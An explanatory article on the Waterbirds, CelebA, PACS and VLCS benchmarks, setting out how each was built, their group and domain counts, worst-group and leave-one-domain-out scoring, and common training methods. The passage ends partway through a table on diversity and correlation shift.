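# Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS and VLCS: what these robustness benchmarks measure and how far their rankings can be trusted

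## What is group robustness, and how do these four datasets test it?

Group robustness is a classifier's ability to stay accurate on each of several predefined groups, not only on average. It matters because a model with high average accuracy can still often fail on a rare kind of input. Machine-learning researchers use four labelled image datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS and VLCS, to compare training methods on this and related problems. On Waterbirds a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and on CelebA it has to tell blond celebrities from the rest. Both tasks are difficult because the training images contain a misleading cue. On PACS and VLCS a model has to name the object in an image whose style or source was absent from its training data.

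In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset they had made by pasting cut-out birds onto landscape photographs. The classifier labelled 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% of the waterbirds on land backgrounds; it mistook the other 40% for landbirds. The table below shows the error and the number of training images for each combination of bird and background. The errors come from their slides for the paper.

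| Bird and background | Training images | Share of training set | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 21% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The landbird and waterbird rows are swapped in that paper's table.

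In Waterbirds, error is higher on rarer combinations of bird and background. The two match in 95% of the training images, so a classifier that used only the background would already be right on 95% of them. Errors on the rare combinations barely change the average accuracy, because researchers weight each combination by its share of the training data. A 40% error rate on a combination that makes up 1.2% of the data lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

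### The basic terms

Researchers divide each dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final score. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images for Waterbirds. The training set is deliberately lopsided, but each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the validation and test sets.

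The standard classifier above came from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training and the baseline in every comparison. Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight.

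A spurious attribute is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, such as the background in Waterbirds or the person's gender in CelebA. A group is all the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so each of these two datasets has four groups. A minority group has few training examples, and the spurious attribute points to the wrong label for them. Researchers usually measure group robustness by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

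Waterbirds has two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. CelebA has only one small group, blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024). Gender is also a more one-sided cue in CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues count 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set as blond, so "male" is strong evidence for "not blond", while "female" is much weaker evidence either way. This was still enough to produce the same kind of failure in the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA, which reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

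### Why the worst group

The case for scoring a model by its worst group rests on a short piece of mathematics. Suppose each group $g$ has its own distribution of labelled images, $P_g$. The training data are then a mixture,

$$P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g,$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are the groups' shares and add up to 1. The test data come from the same groups in other proportions, $Q = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$, and nobody knows the $\beta_g$ in advance. Write $L_g$ for the model's expected loss on group $g$. For any choice of weights,

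$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_g \beta_g L_g \le \max_g L_g,$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. The two sides are equal when the test data come entirely from the worst group. The worst case over all possible weights is therefore the loss of the single worst group, and anyone who lowers that loss lowers the ceiling for every mixture at once.

Given the Waterbirds errors in the table, the model is wrong on 2.7% of images when the groups appear in their training proportions and on about 17% when all four groups are equally common. Its error cannot exceed 40% on any mixture of these groups.

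All of this assumes that the groups stay the same and only their shares change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) argues that the data within a group often change too, especially in minority groups with few samples, and that methods built for changed proportions remain vulnerable to such changes. In Waterbirds, for example, a model has only 56 pictures from which to learn what waterbirds on land look like in general.

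### Subpopulation shift and domain generalization

Waterbirds and CelebA test for subpopulation shift, a change in how common each group is, with every group usually present in training. PACS and VLCS test for domain generalization, which means training on several domains and testing on a new one. A domain is a source or style of image, such as sketches or one photo collection, and PACS and VLCS each have four. Researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth, repeat this for each domain and average the four accuracies.

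*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, formally distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalization. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, and the usual aim is to keep the highest error on any test domain low. In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test data.

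In the notation above, the held-out domain has a training weight of zero, so the inequality is no longer useful. Lowering the worst loss among the three training domains limits the loss on any mixture of them, but the test images come from a fourth domain. Success therefore depends on some regularity in the training domains also holding in the new one, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Comparisons of methods also normally use the average accuracy over the four domains, which can hide large differences between them. On PACS, their ERM model averaged 85.7%, but it got 97.8% on photos and 78.0% on cartoons.

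The two settings are not sharply separated. Koh and colleagues mention test domains that do occur in training but very rarely, and removing the minority groups from Waterbirds moves it from one setting to the other. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and found that ERM's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the usual 5% of mismatched images and 38.4% with none.

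Waterbirds and CelebA come from a different research tradition than PACS and VLCS. Waterbirds and the CelebA hair-colour task come from work on distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst-case loss over a set of possible test distributions. PACS and VLCS belong to domain generalization, which is older. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) already distinguished it from domain adaptation, in which the learner observes the target domain during training. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) defines group robustness as good performance on each of a set of predefined groups, and lists domain generalization as a different notion of robustness.

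Measurements support treating PACS and CelebA as different kinds of test. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated what changes between training and test data in a range of datasets. In PACS, the main change is that some visual features appear in only the training data or only the test data. In a modified version of CelebA, the main change is in how the label correlates with features that appear in both.

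The term "group robustness" therefore fits PACS and VLCS only loosely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the datasets' domains as groups to run a group-based method on them, but the method is then scored on a group it had no data from.

### The methods in the rankings

Four alternatives to ERM recur in these comparisons.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training, it keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each example's update by its group's weight.

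Data balancing makes classes or groups count equally in training, either by dropping examples from the larger ones (subsampling) or by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting). When Idrissi and colleagues subsample by group, they cut every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images.

Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains an ERM model for a limited time and collects the training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second model that gives those images more weight (100 times as much on Waterbirds). The method assumes that a model relying on the spurious attribute will fail where that attribute misleads. On Waterbirds, the collected mistakes included 87.5% of the training images in the worst group.

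Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of an ERM model and retrains only its final layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. They had found that the ERM model with 73.8% accuracy on its worst group reached 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. This suggests that the network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

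A large network can fit every training image. A model with zero loss on all of them also has zero loss on the worst group, so it minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model classified every Waterbirds training image correctly but still did poorly on new pictures of waterbirds on land. With default settings, their group DRO model reached 76.9% test accuracy on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large parameters, which kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, raised this to 84.6%.

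The methods also differ in how many group labels they need. Group DRO and balancing by group need one for every training image, while balancing by class needs only the class labels. Just Train Twice uses group labels only on the validation set, to tune its settings. The main version of last-layer retraining also uses those validation labels to fit the new layer.

Nearly all comparisons start from the same network, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image classifier) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The four papers behind these methods all use it for Waterbirds and CelebA. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose a ResNet-50 for PACS and VLCS, where most earlier work had used the smaller ResNet-18. LaBonte and colleagues also test two newer designs, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin Transformer, again with ImageNet pretraining. The rankings therefore mostly compare ways of adapting a network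 that could tell many kinds of object apart before it was trained on any of the four datasets.

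## How were Waterbirds and CelebA made, and where do their group labels come from?

Sagawa and colleagues chose the proportion of waterbirds on land when they built Waterbirds, which has 56 such images in its training set. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that other researchers made for a different purpose, and its training set happens to include 1,387 images of blond men. Papers usually report the two datasets side by side and score them the same way, but the misleading cue is much stronger in Waterbirds than in CelebA.

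### Waterbirds: cut-out birds on new backgrounds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has a species name and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs of scenes. Sagawa and colleagues combined the two as follows:

1. They labelled each bird by its species name. Seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon) became "waterbirds". Every other species became a "landbird".
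2. They used the mask to cut the bird out of its photograph.
3. They pasted it onto a scene from Places. Water backgrounds come from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest".
4. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and 95% of the landbirds on land and 5% on water.

In Waterbirds, the species name determines the class and the scene category determines the background, so nobody had to look at the finished pictures to label them. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists the species, class and background for each image. Every black-footed albatross shown there is labelled a waterbird and every groove-billed ani a landbird, whatever the scene behind it. One mistake in the species list therefore mislabels every photograph of that species. Hill, LaBonte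 and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the dataset contains wrong labels, but they keep the standard labels for their own experiments.

The 95% is set in a script that other researchers can change to make variants with different backgrounds or group sizes. Sagawa and colleagues warn that rerunning the script doesn't reproduce their dataset exactly, because some of its steps are random. For the standard benchmark, researchers download the finished images.

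Random placement makes the Waterbirds groups easy to interpret. Apart from chance differences, the waterbirds on land have the same mix of species and poses as the waterbirds on water, so if a model does worse on the ones on land, the background is the reason.

### The unusual validation set

CUB's official split has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs. Sagawa and colleagues kept the test set and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each kind of bird on water and half on land.

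They did this to get enough examples of the rare combinations. With the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would be on land, instead of 642. The validation set would have about 13 instead of 133, and one more mistake would lower accuracy on that group by almost 8 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues warn that a balanced validation set like theirs is not typical. In most applications, people would split their data at random, so the validation set would be as skewed as the training set. They balanced theirs to compare training methods under stable settings, and they expected tuning on a skewed one to be "more challenging and noisy".

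A Waterbirds score therefore usually depends on data outside the training set. The validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. This matters most for methods that fit part of the model to validation data, such as last-layer retraining. They can use a balanced set of 532 validation images, 133 from each group, whereas the largest balanced set in the training data has 224. Hill and colleagues point out that Waterbirds is the only one of their four datasets with such a shift between training and held-out data. They retrain the last layer on a held-out fifth of the training set for Waterbirds, but on half of the validation set for the other three.

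### CelebA: groups found in existing photographs

Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2015) to train networks that find a face in a photograph and predict its attributes. They selected 202,599 images of 10,177 people from CelebFaces, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. A professional labelling company marked five key points on each face and labelled it for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat".

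How the company decided on those labels is unknown. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) note in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that CelebA's creators neither described the procedure nor estimated its accuracy. When Wu's team checked the labels, they found many errors.

The official split divides CelebA by person, with roughly 8,000 people for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A model therefore can't score well by memorising particular celebrities' hair colour. But pictures of the same person are alike, and the 180 test images of blond men probably show far fewer than 180 different men.

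Sagawa and colleagues turned this collection into a test of group robustness without adding or changing any images, using the attribute Blond_Hair as the label and Male as the spurious attribute. Both are options in their code, and the CelebA benchmark is one of 1,560 ways to choose a label and a different spurious attribute from the 40 attributes. They call the two hair classes "blond" and "dark", but the second contains everyone not marked as blond, including people with grey hair or none.

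Average accuracy gave little sign of a problem with this task. The system that Liu, Luo and colleagues presented in 2015 classified blond hair with 95% accuracy, and a later ERM model reached a similar 94.8% even though it misclassified most blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO with a chosen attribute that wasn't quite the right one. They replaced Male with Wearing_Lipstick and added four attributes they regarded as distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Together with the hair label, these attributes made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on those groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the original groups and 37.8% for ERM. The method still helped with imprecise groups, but this was a fairly mild test because wearing lipstick is closely associated with gender.

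Unlike the waterbirds on land, blond men are not a random sample of their class. They may differ from blond women in hair length, make-up, age or the kind of photograph, and a model could rely on any of these. Lower accuracy on blond men shows that something associated with gender affects the model, though not necessarily gender itself.

An experiment in *SAGE* (2026), which introduces a method for generating extra training images, gives some support to this view. The researchers retrained the last layer of an ERM model on either real images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups, or generated images, balanced over many smaller clusters. On Waterbirds, the real images gave slightly better worst-group accuracy (89.7% against at most 88.6%). On CelebA, the generated images did much better (up to 82.6% against 62.8%). The researchers think the four CelebA groups are too coarse, because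 a few types of picture can still dominate a group. They say the gap also arose partly because they drew the real images only once, without the repeated sampling that normally steadies this method.

### The groups in numbers

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
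| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| CelebA | Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

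*SAGE* and *Mind the GAP* (2024) give the same counts for all three splits. Hill and colleagues give 2,225 for each of the two landbird groups in the test set, but this must be a misprint, since the total would be 60 images short. The training sets haven't changed since 2019, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists the same eight training counts.

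In CelebA, the group proportions are similar in all three splits, and blond men make up about 0.9% of each. Sagawa and colleagues could not even out the proportions as they had for Waterbirds, because they could not produce more photographs of blond men.

The Waterbirds test set is balanced only by background, although *SAGE* describes it as approximately group-balanced. Landbirds make up 78% of the images, and each landbird group is three and a half times as large as each waterbird group.

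### How far the spurious attribute alone can get

These counts show how useful each misleading cue is by itself. Suppose a model sees only the spurious attribute $a$, meaning the background or the person's gender. To get as many training images right as possible, it should give the more common label $y$ for each value of $a$. Its accuracy is then

$$\sum_a \max_y \hat{P}(y, a),$$

where $\hat{P}(y, a)$ is the share of training images with that label and that attribute.

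In Waterbirds, this model predicts "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land one. It classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%.

In CelebA, the corresponding rule would be to call every woman blond and every man not blond. That gets 22,880 + 66,874 = 89,754 of the 162,770 training images right, or 55.1%. It does badly because three quarters of the women aren't blond. Since "not blond" is the better guess for both women and men, a model that uses only gender does best by always answering "not blond", which is right 85.1% of the time.

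| Rule | Training | Validation | Test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: go by the background | 95.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Waterbirds: always "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| CelebA: women blond, men not | 55.1% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 0% |
| CelebA: always "not blond" | 85.1% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 0% |

The Waterbirds test figures here weight every image equally. With the usual weighting by each group's share of the training set, the background rule has an average test accuracy of 95.0%, even though it uses no information about the bird.

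Every rule in the table gets 0% on its worst group, as would any other fixed rule that uses only the attribute. Such a rule assigns the same label to waterbirds on land and landbirds on land, so it always gets one of those groups wrong. The ERM models from Sagawa and colleagues had worst-group accuracy well above 0% on both datasets, so they must have used the bird or the hair to some extent.

"Spurious correlation" therefore means different things in the two datasets. In Waterbirds, the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training images correctly. In CelebA, a model can't reliably predict hair colour from gender alone, but gender can still influence its prediction when the hair colour is hard to judge, since the training set has 48 non-blond men for every blond one.

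### Class imbalance in both datasets

One class is much more common than the other in both training sets. Landbirds make up 76.8% of Waterbirds, and people who aren't blond make up 85.1% of CelebA. Bayes' rule separates the effect of this imbalance from that of the spurious attribute. Let $y = 1$ stand for the rarer class, which is "waterbird" or "blond". Then

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid a)}{P(y=0 \mid a)} = \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} \times \frac{P(a \mid y=1)}{P(a \mid y=0)}.$$

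The first factor on the right is the odds of the rarer class before considering the attribute, and the second is how much the attribute changes those odds.

| What the model sees | Odds from class sizes | Factor from the attribute | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water background | 0.30 | 19 | 85.2% waterbird |
| Land background | 0.30 | 0.053 (1/19) | 1.6% waterbird |
| Woman | 0.18 | 1.8 | 24.2% blond |
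| Man | 0.18 | 0.12 (about 1/8) | 2.0% blond |

In Waterbirds, the background changes the odds that a bird is a waterbird by a factor of 19 in either direction, which is enough to outweigh the difference in class sizes. In CelebA, the odds start at almost six to one against blond hair. The label "male" cuts the odds of blond hair to about an eighth of their starting value, but "female" less than doubles them, so they stay well below even for women too.

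The imbalance also hides part of the link between gender and hair colour. If both hair classes were equally common, and the share of men within each stayed the same, 65% of the women and 11% of the men would be blond. Calling every woman blond and every man not blond would then be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. With the same adjustment to Waterbirds, the background rule would still be right 95% of the time.

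Yang and colleagues split the problem in a similar way, writing a classifier's prediction as the product of a term for the features that define the class, a term for the attributes and a term for the class sizes. They list both Waterbirds and CelebA as having a spurious correlation and class imbalance. They also list Waterbirds as having attribute imbalance, which means that one value of the attribute is much rarer than another. Only 26% of its training images have a water background, while 42% of CelebA's training images show men.

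The worst group in each dataset has both problems. Waterbirds on land belong to the rarer class and have the wrong background, while landbirds on water have only the second problem. The ERM model's error rate fits this, since it was almost twice as high for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on water. However, the model also had fewer training images of waterbirds on land, so we can't determine from the error rates alone how much each problem contributed.

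Balancing only the classes affects the two datasets differently. In CelebA, cutting the non-blond class to the size of the blond one removes no blond men, so their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds to 1,113 images leaves only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water. Hill and colleagues found that this kind of balancing hurts worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which they attribute to losing images from groups that were already small.

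A method can also raise accuracy on blond men by making the model more likely to predict "blond" for everyone, even if gender affects its predictions as much as before. Checking accuracy on blond women helps to detect this, because they belong to the same rare class but their gender doesn't bias the model towards the wrong answer. If accuracy improves by a similar amount for both groups, the method has probably corrected for the class imbalance rather than the spurious correlation.

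## How were PACS and VLCS made, and what counts as a group in them?

In PACS and VLCS, a group is a domain, which is a style of picture in PACS and a collection of photographs in VLCS. The domain label identifies only the style or collection an image belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues chose a misleading cue for Waterbirds and another for CelebA, but no one chose such a cue for PACS or VLCS.

### VLCS: four photo collections

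VLCS grew out of *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which argued that image datasets meant to represent the visual world each had a recognisable bias. Torralba and Efros tested this by training a simple linear classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". They used 1,000 images from each dataset for training and 300 others from each for testing. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. The twelve datasets included all four that became VLCS.

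Part of the explanation is that the datasets have different subjects, such as city streets or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly shows cars from the side, PASCAL shows them from unusual angles, and LabelMe often shows them partly hidden.

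These differences hurt recognition. Torralba and Efros trained each car classifier on a single dataset and scored it by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a car above images without one. The mean score was 53.4 on the dataset used for training and 27.5 on the others. Caltech-101 had the largest fall, from 96.9 to 26.7, while PASCAL's score fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. Torralba and Efros suggested four causes: which pictures the collectors chose, how photographers framed the objects, how labellers defined each class, and which images served as examples of "not a car".

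More recent datasets have the same problem. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2025) repeated the game with modern networks, using three large, varied collections. The classifier identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), including Torralba and Efros, tested how well training methods handle dataset bias in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. They took PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09, kept five classes that all four share (bird, car, chair, dog and person), trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. Later papers often credit this combination to Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013), who used it a year later in *Unbiased Metric Learning*. The name VLCS comes from the initials of VOC, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN. It contains 10,729 photographs, according to *Rethinking the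 Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

Khosla and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as whether a photograph contains a car. In the benchmark researchers use now, the model must choose one of the five classes.

Caltech-101's pictures centre on a single object, while the other three VLCS domains show whole scenes (*Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, 2015). Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, attribute most of the shift between the four domains to camera type, lighting and point of view.

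### PACS: four styles of picture

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) made PACS because they thought VLCS was a poor test. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* argues that photographs are so plentiful that anyone who needs a model for a new kind of photograph could collect more of them, whereas sketches and particular styles of art are scarce. It also argues that neural networks had already closed much of the gap between photo collections.

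PACS uses seven classes that several existing collections had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Its four domains contain 9,991 images.

| Domain | Where the images came from |
|---|---|
| Photo | Caltech-256, Sketchy, Google Images |
| Art painting | Google Images |
| Cartoon | Google Images |
| Sketch | Sketchy, TU-Berlin |

To compare the two datasets, Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses on a new domain. They compared a network trained on the test domain itself with one trained on the other three domains. The average loss was 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. The domains' average network features were also further apart in PACS.

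If the loss on VLCS is small, a domain generalization method has little to gain. Their results fit this. Plain ERM on the three training domains averaged 72.0% on VLCS, better than all the earlier specialised methods they compared, and their own method added only 0.1 points. On PACS, their method raised the average from 67.1% to 69.2%.

The argument is sound, but a smaller shift doesn't make VLCS the easier dataset. Adding the losses back to the ERM scores gives an accuracy without any change of domain of about 82% on VLCS and 87% on PACS, so VLCS is harder even without a shift. Li and colleagues also used AlexNet, an early image classifier. With the larger ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues got ERM averages of 85.3% on PACS and 77.1% on VLCS, so VLCS now has the lower score despite its supposedly smaller shift.

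One reason, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Contrastive ACE*, is that objects in PACS are centred and fill most of the picture, while in VLCS their size varies a lot between domains. A network trained on a picture of a small bird against the sun and the sea may learn more about the background than about the bird.

### Leave-one-domain-out

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, illustrates leave-one-domain-out testing with a model trained on photos, art and cartoons and tested on sketches. With the procedure that Li and colleagues set for PACS, this works as follows:

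1. Set aside all 3,929 sketches.
2. Split the 6,062 images in the other three domains into nine parts for training and one part for validation, or about 5,456 and 606 images.
3. Train on the larger part and use the smaller one to choose the model.
4. Measure accuracy on all the sketches.
5. Start again with photos as the test domain, then art, then cartoons, and average the four accuracies.

If $f_{-d}$ is the model trained without domain $d$, the final score is

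$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{d} \mathrm{acc}_d(f_{-d}).$$

The score therefore describes four different models. Researchers disagree about which validation data may be used to choose each model, and the results depend on which data is used.

Every domain counts for a quarter of the score, whatever its size. The smallest domain in each dataset, photos in PACS and Caltech-101 in VLCS, is also the easiest. In Yu and colleagues' results, ERM gets 97.4% on photos and 96.9% on Caltech-101. Counting every image equally would lower their PACS average from 85.3% to 83.1% and their VLCS average from 77.1% to 74.3%.

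The test sets also vary between papers. Cappio Borlino and colleagues test on the whole left-out domain for PACS, but on a fixed 30% of it for VLCS.

### Images per class and domain

The tables below give the class counts for the commonly used copies of the datasets, which have a separate folder for each class in each domain.

| PACS | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
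| Dog | 189 | 379 | 389 | 772 | 1,729 |
| Elephant | 202 | 255 | 457 | 740 | 1,654 |
| Giraffe | 182 | 285 | 346 | 753 | 1,566 |
| Guitar | 186 | 184 | 135 | 608 | 1,113 |
| Horse | 199 | 201 | 324 | 816 | 1,540 |
| House | 280 | 295 | 288 | 80 | 943 |
| Person | 432 | 449 | 405 | 160 | 1,446 |
| Total | 1,670 | 2,048 | 2,344 | 3,929 | 9,991 |

| VLCS | VOC 2007 | LabelMe | Caltech-101 | SUN09 | Total |
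|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 330 | 80 | 237 | 21 | 668 |
| Car | 699 | 1,209 | 123 | 933 | 2,964 |
| Chair | 428 | 89 | 118 | 1,036 | 1,671 |
| Dog | 420 | 43 | 67 | 31 | 561 |
| Person | 1,499 | 1,235 | 870 | 1,261 | 4,865 |
| Total | 3,376 | 2,656 | 1,415 | 3,282 | 10,729 |

The domain sums for PACS match the four totals in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), and the overall sum for VLCS matches the total given by Yu and colleagues. These matches don't confirm the individual cells, including the smallest in each table (80 houses in Sketch and 21 birds in SUN09).

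The PACS domains differ in class proportions as well as style. Houses and people make up only 6% of the images in Sketch, but 35% in the other three domains. This matters when Sketch is the test domain, because a model also learns how common each class is in training. The three training domains have nearly as many houses (863) as dogs (957), while Sketch has almost ten times as many dogs as houses. If a drawing gives equal evidence for a house and a dog, a model that follows the training proportions will put the chance of a house, rather than a dog, at 47%, when the right figure for Sketch is 9%.

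The proportions vary even more in VLCS. Chairs are 3% of the images in LabelMe and 32% in SUN09, and cars are 9% in Caltech-101 and 46% in LabelMe. "Person" is the most common class in all four domains, so a model that always answers "person" averages 47.7% accuracy on VLCS, compared with 17.3% on PACS.

Some VLCS results are worse than they first appear. In *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, a classifier trained only on Caltech-101 got 96.0% on that collection and 32.4% on LabelMe. Answering "person" for every LabelMe image would have got 46.5%.

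### What a domain label leaves out

On Waterbirds and CelebA, a group combines a label with a spurious attribute. The nearest equivalent in PACS and VLCS would be one class in one domain, such as houses in Sketch. PACS would then have 28 groups and VLCS 20. Researchers normally report accuracy over a whole domain rather than for each of these groups, so rare classes have little effect on the result. A model could misclassify every house in Sketch and lose only 2.0 percentage points of accuracy on that domain. On SUN09, a VLCS domain, it could misclassify every bird and dog and lose 1.6.

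Scoring the cells separately would give unreliable accuracies for some of them, because they contain very few images. One more mistake on the SUN09 bird images changes their accuracy by almost 5 points, and a 30% test split would contain only about six of these images.

A domain label also covers many differences at once. In VLCS, each domain is a separate collection that reflects its collectors' preferences in viewpoint, framing, scenes and mix of classes. In PACS, each domain is a style, but the photos come from three sources and the sketches from two, so the images within each of those domains differ in other ways too. When a model fails on sketches, the cause could be the missing colour and texture, the different class proportions, or some habit of the people who drew them. The cause of a failure is much easier to identify in the Waterbirds experiment, since Sagawa and colleagues changed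 only the background.

Torralba and Efros saw their datasets as attempts to represent the same visual world rather than as separate domains, and they considered the differences between them faults in how the images were collected. In VLCS, those faults stand in for the changes a model might encounter in use.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues classify the main change in PACS as diversity shift (features found only in training or only in test images) and the main change in their modified CelebA as correlation shift (shared features whose link to the label changes). They give a formula for each. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on how well a family of simpler models performs under such changes, adopts the distinction, calling it "particularly useful".

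Let $z$ be a feature of an image that doesn't determine its label, such as the background. Write $p$ for its distribution in training and $q$ for its distribution at test time. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. The two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

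Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that are rare in either set from adding much to the correlation shift.

Suppose style is the only feature, a model trains on photos, paintings and cartoons, and the test set is all sketches. No style occurs in both the training and test sets, so the diversity shift is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = 1$ and the correlation shift is 0.

If both kinds of bird are equally common in Waterbirds, land and water backgrounds each make up half of the training and test images, so the background has no diversity shift. But a bird on water is a waterbird with probability 0.95 in training and 0.5 in the test set. The probability of each of the two labels therefore changes by 0.45, for a total of 0.9, and the total is the same for land backgrounds. The correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9) = 0.45$.

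Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to extract them by distinguishing training images from test images. They then estimate how these features are distributed in each set and apply the formulas to the estimates. The table shows their results next to figures calculated from the group counts as in the Waterbirds example.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Basis |
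|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | Estimate by Ye and colleagues |
| CelebA, modified version | 0.02 | 0.29 | Estimate by Ye and colleagues |
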